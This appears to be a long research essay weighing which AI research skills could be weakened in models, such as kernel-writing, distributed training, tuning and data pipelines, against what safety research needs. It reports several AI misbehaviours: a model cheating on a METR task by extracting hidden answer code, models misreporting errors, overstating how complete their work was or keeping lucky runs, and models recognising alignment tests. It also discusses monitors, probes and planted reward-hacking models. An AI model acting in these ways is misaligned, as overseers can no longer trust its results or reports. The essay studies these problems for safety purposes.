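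Other false speedups involve no cheating. A kernel can gain a lot by using less precise numbers than the original, or seem fast only because the original was slow. Evaluators can check for false speedups by testing fresh inputs, running the grader separately and comparing against the best existing library. They can also calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. The fused operation described above has to move 4 gigabytes, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.17 milliseconds on an MI455X can't have done all the work.

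Anthropic used to treat its models' failure on a GPU kernel task, and on a task about speeding up the training of a small language model, as evidence that they lacked the skills to accelerate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports scores on these tasks.

| | Kernel task, best speedup | Training task, average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372 times | 51 times |
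| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times | 61 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431 times | 70 times |
| Anthropic's estimate for a human expert | 200 times in 8 hours, 300 times in 40 hours | 4 times in 4 to 8 hours |

The kernel scores sound more dramatic than they are. Anthropic estimates that an expert gets the first 200-fold gain in one working day and needs four more days for the remaining factor of 1.5. Mythos 5 beats the expert's 40-hour result by a factor of 1.44, which is still impressive. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* shows a similar pattern on a real system. A new DeepSeek model first ran on AMD's MI355X at 20 tokens a second per chip. After 26 days and 31 sets of changes, including fused operations, new kernels and 4-bit parameters, it reached 2,256. Most of that 110-fold gain reflects how poor the first version was.

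The training task shows the trend more reliably because Anthropic averaged about 30 attempts per model. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, achieved a 4x speedup, and Mythos 5 achieved 70x a year later. But Anthropic discovered that its earlier runs had used whatever type of CPU was available, which affected the measured time. When it repeated the test on one fixed type, Mythos Preview's score rose from 42 to 61. Scores also depend on effort as well as skill. Opus 4.8 scored only 33, below Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of further optimization, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

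By the time of Mythos 5, recent models had passed the human thresholds on all but one task in the suite, so the tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the danger level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, published that September, reports that the company didn't run the tasks. Dropping them as a safety argument was reasonable, but the scores are also useful for shaping. A company that tries to make a model worse at kernels needs to measure kernel skill before and after, and a test that is too easy to determine whether a model is dangerous could still detect a large drop.

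### Finding out what broke

These tasks give a model clean code and a clear score. Much of the work in distributed training is figuring out why a job has slowed or stopped, using logs that may be misleading. Anthropic's replacement test, CoBench, is closer to this work. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the diagnosis against the cause the engineers identified, which isn't in the snapshot.

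Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for an internal model, Model 2, on what appears to be this test. In a later run on slightly more problems, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 but slightly lower than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suspects that the test understates Mythos 5.1's ability. The model tends to investigate for less time, and staff found it somewhat more useful for such work.

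CoBench is an imperfect measure of distributed training skill because it covers many kinds of internal faults and tests only whether the model can find them. Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at writing kernels and worse at diagnosing faults. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the two skills don't always improve together.

Mythos 5 still sometimes states unverified guesses as facts. When an Anthropic engineer asked it to watch a software release that affected the company's classifiers, it reported no errors because it had searched for one error name while 77,000 errors built up under another. After the engineer learned of the problem, the model investigated but still undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Anthropic found similar guesses in 41 of 886 sampled uses. A mistake like that could waste days of computing on a training run with thousands of chips.

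### The three-day move to AMD chips

Tom Brown's claim that Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days is the most striking evidence of real kernel skill, but the figure covers only prompt processing for one Claude model on the MI355X, at a useful speed, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). Prompt processing, the stage when the model reads its input, handles many tokens together, so most of it is large matrix multiplication. Writing the answer is limited by memory and needs different kernels. Moving all of Claude's training and serving would be a far larger job.

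*Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that this kind of work used to take up to 12 months. Brown had told a similar story in July. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, one engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. A graph showed the model's performance rising the whole time.

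The work won't transfer directly to the chips Anthropic is buying. Anthropic's agreement with AMD covers up to 2 gigawatts of the newer MI455X, and Shan and colleagues point out that this chip has a completely different instruction set and needs different kernels. The ability to write kernels quickly is therefore worth more to Anthropic, since every new generation of chips could require new ones.

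Agents that write kernels also need GPUs to test their code. Shan and colleagues describe a GPU shortage inside AMD that has got worse since engineers began using coding agents. An engineer who once needed a couple of machines for testing may now run dozens of agents, each of which has to try its code on a GPU. A company short of compute therefore can't get unlimited kernels just by running more copies of a model.

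### Where safety research needs the same engineering

Most safety engineering is very different from writing GPU kernels or distributed training code. To show typical uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic picked sessions near the median for value, and two of them involved safety work. In one, an interpretability researcher wanted to steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Claude read the existing code, built the tool, fixed a problem with an expired access key and ran the experiment. In the other, a safeguards engineer needed safety test prompts in six languages. Neither session required a new kernel. Two sessions are too few to show how safety teams spend their time, but they fit the claim that these teams mostly need ordinary programming.

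The claim gets weaker when researchers study big models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that people can understand what each feature means. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens.

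An autoencoder used to interpret a model can be larger than the model itself. At each layer, a typical 70-billion-parameter model represents a token with 8,192 numbers. An autoencoder with 16 million features needs 8,192 parameters per feature to read these activations and another 8,192 to reconstruct them, or 262 billion in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes 4.2 terabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as training the model.

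Training sparse autoencoders for interpretability also benefits from new kernels. If only 32 features are active on a token, reconstructing the activations needs only 32 columns of the decoder matrix, but an ordinary kernel multiplies all 16 million. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels that skip the zeros, which they considered important for their largest autoencoders. Finding the active features still takes a full multiplication, so the total computation doesn't shrink by the same factor.

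Activations are also hard to store. At 16 bits per number, a single layer's activations for 40 billion tokens fill 655 terabytes, and a model of this size might have 80 layers. Researchers also want the activations in random order, which is awkward when they are spread across many disks. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (Anthropic, 2024) describes how shuffling them became a distributed-systems problem. Researchers could instead rerun the model whenever they need the activations. For 40 billion tokens, that would take 64 MI455X chips about three hours at 40 percent of their peak speed, so it may well be cheaper than storage.

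A linear probe can monitor a model by multiplying its activations by learned weights to detect, for example, whether a conversation is about weapons. The probe adds roughly a ten-millionth to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter model, so a company could easily run one on every response. But fast serving code fuses operations to keep intermediate results out of HBM, and the probe may need those results. Someone then has to change the serving code without slowing it down. Researchers who want to look at attention weights have the same problem with FlashAttention, which never writes them out.

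For safety classifiers, which are separate models that check for dangerous requests and answers, clever design can save more compute than kernel work. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7 percent to the compute used for serving in early 2025. Its *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported using roughly one-fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange fully, by screening all traffic with lightweight classifiers and sending only suspicious cases to ones that need more compute.

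The last case is reinforcement learning on large test models. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular flaw, such as cheating on tests, to test ways of detecting or removing it. Full training would take the 1.12 terabytes of memory calculated earlier, but researchers can often freeze the original parameters and train a small adapter instead. If the adapter has 1 percent as many parameters as the model, training takes about 150 gigabytes plus activations, which fits on one MI455X. Adapters don't help answer questions such as whether a company's real training process makes its models worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 thought about being graded more often as training progressed. A safety team can only study this if somebody has built and run the full-scale system.

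### How much of this is new work

Public software libraries do most of what a small safety team needs. PyTorch can split a model across chips, vLLM and SGLang serve open models quickly, and other packages train adapters or record activations. Some of these libraries stop being enough sooner than others.

| Safety task | When existing tools are usually enough | When someone has to build more |
|---|---|---|
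| Sparse autoencoders | Small and medium-sized open models | Millions of features on a frontier model, where sparse kernels help a lot |
| Activations | A few layers, or recomputing them when needed | Many layers and billions of tokens in random order |
| Monitoring | Probes on an open model | A company's own serving system, with fused kernels that discard the activations |
| Reinforcement learning | Adapters on open models | Full training of a frontier-sized model |

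Only the sparse autoencoders clearly need new kernels, and released code covers part of that need. The rest of the work is mostly moving data, connecting systems and debugging failed jobs. Inside a frontier company, capabilities teams will usually have built the training and serving systems already, so a safety team only has to adapt them. It still needs engineers, or a model, that can understand those systems.

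Moving to new hardware can mean redoing this work. If a company moves its models to AMD chips, it has to port its interpretability tools too. AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude to speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. Much of that software is public, so safety researchers who rent AMD chips should also benefit.

### Scoring both skills

Nobody has published how many hours safety and capabilities teams spend on either skill, so the shares in this table are guesses. As before, they leave out AI help, and k is 5.

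| Question | Kernel-writing | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | 10 percent for capabilities, 1 percent for safety | 20 percent for capabilities, 8 percent for safety |
| Speed lost without the skill | 8 percent and 0.8 percent | 16 percent and 6.4 percent |
| Bottleneck | Mainly compute, for both sides | Compute, and engineers on the safety side |
| Shared benefit | Large once the kernels are in a common library | Moderate, because each new experiment may need its own setup |
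| Other sources | Other models, public libraries and expensive specialists | Public libraries for small jobs, but few people with experience of huge ones |

By these guesses, weakening kernel-writing skill slows capabilities teams ten times as much as safety teams, while weakening distributed-training skill slows them only two and a half times as much. Kernel-writing is therefore the better skill to weaken, although the shared benefit makes the true ratio for it smaller than ten to one.

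The larger objection is that capabilities teams could get kernels elsewhere. Opus 4.7, an older public model, reached 86 percent of Mythos 5's best speedup on Anthropic's kernel task. If that holds for real kernels, which are harder, a company that weakened this skill in its newest model would barely slow anyone who could still use the old one. The restriction would matter more for skills that only the newest models have, which may include moving a whole model to unfamiliar chips with almost no help.

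Distributed training is a poor skill to weaken as a whole, because safety researchers need a model that can get a job running on eight or 64 chips and work out why it crashed. They have much less use for one that can make a run on 100,000 chips another 5 percent more efficient. Large-scale tuning is a better target by itself, but it relies on a lot of the same knowledge about networks, memory and failures, so it might be difficult to weaken without damaging the small-scale skills.

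## Architecture search, hyperparameter tuning and data pipelines

Fast kernels and well-run clusters make a training run cheaper, but someone still has to choose the network's design, its settings and its training text. Much of the skill is knowing which results from small experiments to trust.

### How small runs predict a large one

Researchers usually judge a training run by its loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, on text kept out of training. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8 percent. Perplexity is the same measurement expressed as e raised to the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that perplexity is key to understanding how AI advances. Kaplan agrees that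 it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

To test a change of design, researchers train several small models with the old design and several with the new one, using a different amount of compute for each. They then fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to each set of results:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and A and α set the curve's height and steepness. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some small runs out of the fit to check whether the curve predicts them. If it does, the researchers extend both curves to the size of the planned run and see which is lower.

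The forecast can magnify small mistakes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats the fit as a straight line through logarithms, which makes the forecast a weighted sum of the small results. Suppose there are five small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the planned run is 1,000 times larger than the biggest of them. The biggest small run then has a weight of 1.2 and the smallest a weight of −0.8. If bad settings make the smallest model's loss 1 percent too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast comes out 0.8 percent too low, so the company would expect a better model than it gets.

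### Turning a lower loss into a compute multiplier

Suppose the old design reaches a loss of 2.50 and the new one reaches 2.45 with the same compute. To get the compute multiplier, work out how much more compute the old design would need to reach 2.45. Over a short stretch of the curve, loss is roughly proportional to C^(−α). Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates of α for language models as low as 0.05, which gives

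multiplier = (2.50 / 2.45)^(1/0.05) = 1.0204²⁰ ≈ 1.5

A 2 percent drop in loss therefore equals the gain from 50 percent more compute, or lets the company train an equally good model with a third less compute.

The steep conversion also makes small multipliers hard to measure. A 1.1x multiplier lowers a loss of 2.50 by only 0.012, which random variation between runs could easily hide. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports forecasts for models of up to 7 billion parameters that were off by 0.15 percent on average and 0.96 percent at worst. With α at 0.05, those errors are equivalent to changes in compute of 3 and 21 percent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8 percent. That is far too rough for choosing between two similar designs, though it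 may be good enough for deciding whether to collect more data. Comparisons are safer than single forecasts because many errors shift both curves by the same amount.

The floor barely affects the multiplier but greatly affects the forecast. If the floor is 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues used, and the curve is equally steep at a loss of 2.50, the multiplier is still about 1.5. But at 1,000 times the compute, the old design's predicted loss is 1.77 without a floor and 2.04 with one.

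Predicting what a model can do is harder than predicting its loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of success on test problems were useful only when the largest model used to fit them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute.

### When a gain shrinks with size

A multiplier can change as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Conversely, a change may look good on a small model and do nothing for a large one.

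Optimizers are a well-studied example. Most developers have used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP work on whole matrices of parameters, and the papers introducing new optimizers have often claimed that they train models twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with carefully tuned AdamW. It found that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned, and that changing only the learning rate could make it up to twice as fast. Against well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup was 1.4x for models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1x for models with 1.2 billion. If the speedup kept shrinking at the same rate on a logarithmic scale, it would disappear at about 3 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model.

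Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gain stayed near 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With the wrong adjustment, it quickly vanished. They suspect that badly chosen settings explain the earlier decline. This is plausible, since Wen and colleagues tuned directly only on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for the largest. But Wen and colleagues also measured the 1.1x gain with eight times the usual amount of text, so the two results may not conflict. The developer of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, chose a version of Muon, which suggests that it expected the gain to persist at that size.

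### Finding good settings and moving them to a larger model

Testing every combination of six hyperparameters with five possible values each would take 15,625 runs. Wen and colleagues instead varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the process until no change improved the result. One pass takes about 30 runs, which is feasible for a small model but not for a frontier one.

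Hyperparameter transfer avoids searching at full size by calculating the large model's settings from those that worked on a small one. The best-known method, maximal update parametrization or μP, keeps each training step's effect on a layer's outputs the same at every width. In a layer of width d, each output is a sum of d products of a weight and an input. An AdamW step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, and the changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so the output moves by about d times the learning rate. If engineers widen the layer from 512 to 4,096, they have to divide the learning rate by eight, for example from 0.004 to 0.0005.

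The rule depends on the optimizer. For Muon on a square matrix, the learning rate should stay constant as the width grows. Anyone who applied AdamW's rule would train the wider model at a rate eight times too low and might conclude that Muon doesn't scale.

Transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones also has limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports transferring settings from models with 38 million active parameters to ones with about 2 billion total parameters. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes reliable transfer as an open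 problem for models with more than 128 small experts.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The loss is measured on held-out text from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. Contestants publish their code, so each new record builds on the last.

The contest started from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took the equivalent of 45 minutes to train a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025. Progress then stalled until July, when new improvements brought the record to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In March 2026 the record was about 86 seconds, roughly 31 times faster than the original.

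Most of that gain came from known techniques. In a rough sorting of the 77 records by origin, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contributors adapted made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest, including Muon, made it another 1.6 times faster. The contest can therefore produce techniques that are useful for much larger models, but a loss target for a tiny model also rewards tricks that work nowhere else.

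AI agents made small contributions at first. *Aster* (2026) lists gains of 1.3 percent for Hiverge, 0.9 percent for Locus and 1.6 percent for Aster. The Aster system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how kernels loaded data and by avoiding repeated calculations. A fourth system, Station, found that compiled code had ignored one of the settings for months. Two frequent contributors estimated that each further 1 percent takes a person about 16 hours. At that rate, Aster's gain would take about 26 hours of skilled work.

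### What agents can do on the optimizer track

A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster kernels don't help. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the parameters' starting values and some hyperparameters. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company Prime Intellect gave two coding agents two weeks on its spare GPUs. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

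People have since gone well past that. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares newer models with a human record of 2,600 steps and an unimproved baseline of 3,290.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
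| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 achieved 82 percent of the improvement that people had made. After a day it was barely ahead of Opus 5, which means much of its lead came from improvements it found over the following week. Run length doesn't explain the whole lead, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran for six days and gained much less. Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.7 had in May, which suggests that conditions differed between the two tests.

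Agents can also mistake luck for progress. When testers reran code from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the timed contest, the apparent gains disappeared because the agents had kept their luckiest runs. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that the optimizer track guards against this by requiring a record to hold on average over eight runs with different random seeds.

It's harder to tell how many of the agents' improvements were new ideas. *AutoScientists* (2026) is more informative because it lists seven changes its team of agents found when improving a small language model through five-minute training runs. Most adjusted existing parts, such as the final learning rate, the initial values of the matrices and the order of two operations in attention. One came from the compiler, and another was a new measurement of the starting point. None is a new kind of network or optimizer, but five-minute runs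 would probably miss one whose benefit grows with scale.

People working with AI also get faster at this sort of optimization as the models improve. In METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

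### An agent team builds an assistant

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger piece of research. They gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and 104 hours to turn a raw 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba into a general assistant. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided what to try next, but they couldn't ask a stronger model for answers.

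The team raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3 on six kinds of task it could test, and from 9.2 to 48.2 on a second set it didn't know about. The gain on the second set shows that the agents hadn't just tuned the model to the questions they could see. Alibaba's own assistant version of the model scored 66.5 and 47.9 on the same two sets. The project cost about $12,000.

The agents used only familiar methods. They trained on public examples of reasoning, used reinforcement learning, averaged the parameters of different models, and trained the result on its own best answers. Their contribution was to combine these steps and make small changes that helped them work. All four agents chose the same public dataset within an hour and tried few alternatives. Much of the public data came from stronger models, so the agents benefited indirectly from models they weren't allowed to use as teachers.

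The agents were good at spotting examples that were too long, too easy or badly formatted, but they rarely checked that the answers in their data were correct. Even so, they matched the company's model. A capabilities team could get a lot of value from agents like these without any original ideas, because it has many known methods to combine and can use a score to see which combination works.

### From web pages to training data

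A data pipeline starts by collecting text. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used its own web crawler, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Programs then extract the main text from each web page and discard menus, advertisements and code that only controls the page's appearance.

The next step removes duplicates. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so engineers use short fingerprints. The makers of FineWeb broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and turned them into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages counted as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction s of their sequences, the chance of catching them is

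1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the program flags two pages as duplicates is 5 percent if they are half the same, 77 percent if they are three-quarters the same, and over 99.9 percent if they are nine-tenths the same. Removing more duplicates doesn't always produce better models. FineWeb reports that removing duplicates across all its crawls at once led to worse models than removing them within each crawl separately. In the oldest crawls, the few pages left after removal across all crawls were worse than the ones removed.

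Engineers then score the remaining pages with a quality classifier. They ask a language model to rate a sample of pages, train a much smaller program to imitate the ratings, and run that program on all the remaining pages. They also decide how much of each source to use. The data available to Wen and colleagues was 93 percent web text, 6 percent code and 1 percent mathematics, and a developer who wants a model that programs better might train it on the code several times. InfoLaw forecasts the loss for mixtures that nobody has trained on yet, which saves many test runs.

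Synthetic data can fill gaps in the training data. A model might rewrite a badly written page, paraphrase a rare document or produce exercises with worked answers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models trained on repeated or paraphrased text followed the same relationship between loss and later test scores, so engineers can use loss to judge whether the extra text helped, but not whether the exercises are correct.

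FineWeb also provided one of the clearest experiments on data choice. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues used a classifier to pick out educational pages, keeping 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. They then trained one model on 350 billion tokens from the full collection and another on 350 billion from the educational part. Both models had the same design and under 2 billion parameters. The educational data raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33 to 37 percent, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. A stricter cutoff raised such scores further but made the model worse at common-sense tests. Developers can therefore use data choice to shape a model's mix of skills as well as its overall level.

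### What safety researchers do with these skills

Safety researchers need tuning whenever they compare training methods. Suppose a team has a new way to stop models from cheating on tests. If it tries 30 settings for its own method and one for the standard method, any advantage it finds may come only from the extra tuning. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) asks optimizer papers to report every value tried and whether each method got the same tuning budget, and papers on safety training should do the same. Comparing safety methods is harder because the team has to measure both cheating and ability. At a high enough learning rate, almost any method will stop the cheating by ruining the model, so the team has to compare methods at equal levels of remaining ability.

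Forecasts have a direct use in safety policy. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. A company would need to fit a scaling law to know whether its next run will cross a limit, and outsiders need the same skill to check the numbers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, so a larger share of code in the training data might explain some of the change.

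Architecture research can help or hurt safety. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with most of their connections set to zero, which made it much easier to trace how the models carried out simple tasks. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute for the same ability. Reducing that compute would be a safety advance, and it takes the same skills as finding a compute multiplier. However, Meta researchers published a design in 2024 that feeds a model's internal numbers back into it instead of having it write out its reasoning in words. If such designs became standard, monitors would have much less written reasoning to check.

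Data pipelines are the main way for developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Engineers can take the program that finds educational pages and train it on different labels to find pages about making pathogens. Pipelines also help explain strange model behavior. In 2025, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned a fictional company from Anthropic's experiments on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to transcripts of those experiments, which it had published online and then collected as training data. Finding such a source requires a searchable copy of the data, and engineers may have to retrain the model without that source to prove it caused the behavior.

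### Scoring the three skills

The shares of work in this table are guesses, as they were for kernels and distributed training, and k is again 5.

| Question | Architecture and optimizer search | Tuning and forecasting | Data pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work | 10 percent for capabilities, 2 percent for safety | 10 percent and 5 percent | 20 percent and 15 percent |
| Speed lost without the skill | 8 percent and 1.6 percent | 8 percent and 4 percent | 16 percent and 12 percent |
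| Bottleneck | Compute for tests, and original ideas | Compute, for both sides | Good text for capabilities, access to a company's data for safety |
| Shared benefit | Cheaper experiments, unless the design is harder to interpret | Small, because each experiment needs its own settings | Large for public datasets |
| Other sources | Papers and rival models | Ordinary search software | Public datasets and filtering code |

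Of the three skills, architecture and optimizer search is the best one to weaken, because capabilities teams would lose five times as much as safety teams. But teams could again switch to another model. Kimi K3 came within ten steps of Opus 5 on the optimizer track, so weakening this skill in a model like Opus 5 would barely affect anyone who could use Kimi instead.

Hyperparameter tuning is a poor target for restrictions on AI models. A company with plenty of chips can replace a model's good guesses with an automatic search over hundreds of runs, but a university safety group that can afford only ten runs needs those guesses and will publish more unfair comparisons without them.

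Data work has the strongest case for inclusion on capabilities grounds, since Patel and Han found that better data had improved efficiency more than better model recipes had. But it doesn't belong on a list of skills with little safety use. Even if the 15 percent guess for safety teams is three times too high, their data work is hard to replace and relies on the same abilities. For example, a model needs the same skill to write a good classifier for weapons knowledge as it does for educational value.

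Anyone who still wants to weaken data skills could target a narrower one, such as choosing the mixture of sources for a very large run, since safety teams seldom need to cut the last half percent of loss. They do need correct labels, because a filter that misclassifies a dangerous document as harmless leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. The agents in *Athanor* built a competitive assistant without checking most of their answers, so safety research may need label checking more than capabilities research does, and that skill is a better candidate for strengthening than for removal.

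## The skills safety research needs and how well models have them

Safety researchers write code, fix bugs and train small models much as other machine-learning researchers do, but they also have to work out whether an encouraging result is real. They often have no benchmark for this, whereas a capabilities team can sometimes use unchecked labels because a benchmark will show whether its model improved.

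### Four kinds of safety work

Suppose an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside models, wants to detect false statements. The researcher collects a few thousand true and false sentences, records the model's activations as it processes them, and trains a linear probe to separate the two groups. This takes ordinary programming and a tiny training run. The probe sorts 98 percent of new sentences correctly. It may be detecting how the model represents falsehood, or only the word "not", if that appeared more often in the false sentences. The code runs without any further checks, but to find out what the probe detects, the researcher has to think of the alternative explanation, write test sentences for which the two explanations predict different results, and check whether changing the activations changes the model's answers.

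People who build evaluations turn a worry, such as a model hiding information from its users, into scenarios and a scoring rule. The software is usually simple, but it's harder to make sure the score measures the behavior they're worried about, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described an experiment in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something looked fake or a temptation looked planted.

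A high score on a capability test can also come from cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so someone had to find them and decide how to count them.

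Studying planted flaws also takes more than engineering. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model and couldn't see its internals or training data, failed. Making such a model takes fine-tuning, synthetic data and debugging, as well as judgement about whether a planted flaw resembles one that would develop by accident. If the planted flaw is much easier to find, a method that detects it may be useless in practice.

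Conceptual argument needs hardly any code. For example, someone might argue that a model is safe because it passed every test. One reply is that a model with bad aims would also pass if it could recognize the tests. The strength of that reply depends on whether training produces such aims and whether any test could have exposed them. Someone good at conceptual argument separates these claims, notices when a word changes meaning partway through the argument, and explains what evidence would change the conclusion.

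| Kind of work | Shared with other machine-learning work | Needed beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Collecting data, small training runs, editing model code | Rival explanations for a clean result |
| Building evaluations | Test environments, scoring programs, statistics | A measure that matches the worry, and suspicion of high scores |
| Training flawed models | Fine-tuning, synthetic data, debugging | Judgement about which flaws are realistic |
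| Conceptual argument | Very little | Clear definitions and reasoning that others can check |

Models already do much of the work in the middle column well. That column includes the steering tool and the multilingual test prompts that Anthropic (2026) described in its June system card.

### Better at the speedrun than at judging arguments

In September, METR (2026) published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that covered both columns. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff researcher. METR added three tests. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of the public contest. In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) uses a set of conceptual arguments that people have rated.

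Mythos 5.1 was markedly better at the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. It was below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA, the two tests that required the most judgement, although it generally did better than public models. The researcher METR interviewed had noticed the same weakness. METR suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks like the speedrun, which would make that result poor evidence of its general engineering ability. The summary describes the results without giving scores, so the size of the gap to experts is unclear. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

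METR's tests of the models before and after show the same pattern. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results can be scored quickly and automatically. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

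Anthropic's staff saw related faults in daily use of Mythos 5.1, according to the September system card. Like Mythos 5, it tended to state guesses as facts. It also exaggerated how complete its work was and sometimes kept repeating actions that weren't working. In separate biology tests, the model developed whatever framing a user supplied instead of challenging it, so weak questions got weak answers. If it does the same in safety research, it will help researchers answer bad questions efficiently.

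### Choosing between research proposals

One benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests judgement about safety research directly. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing.

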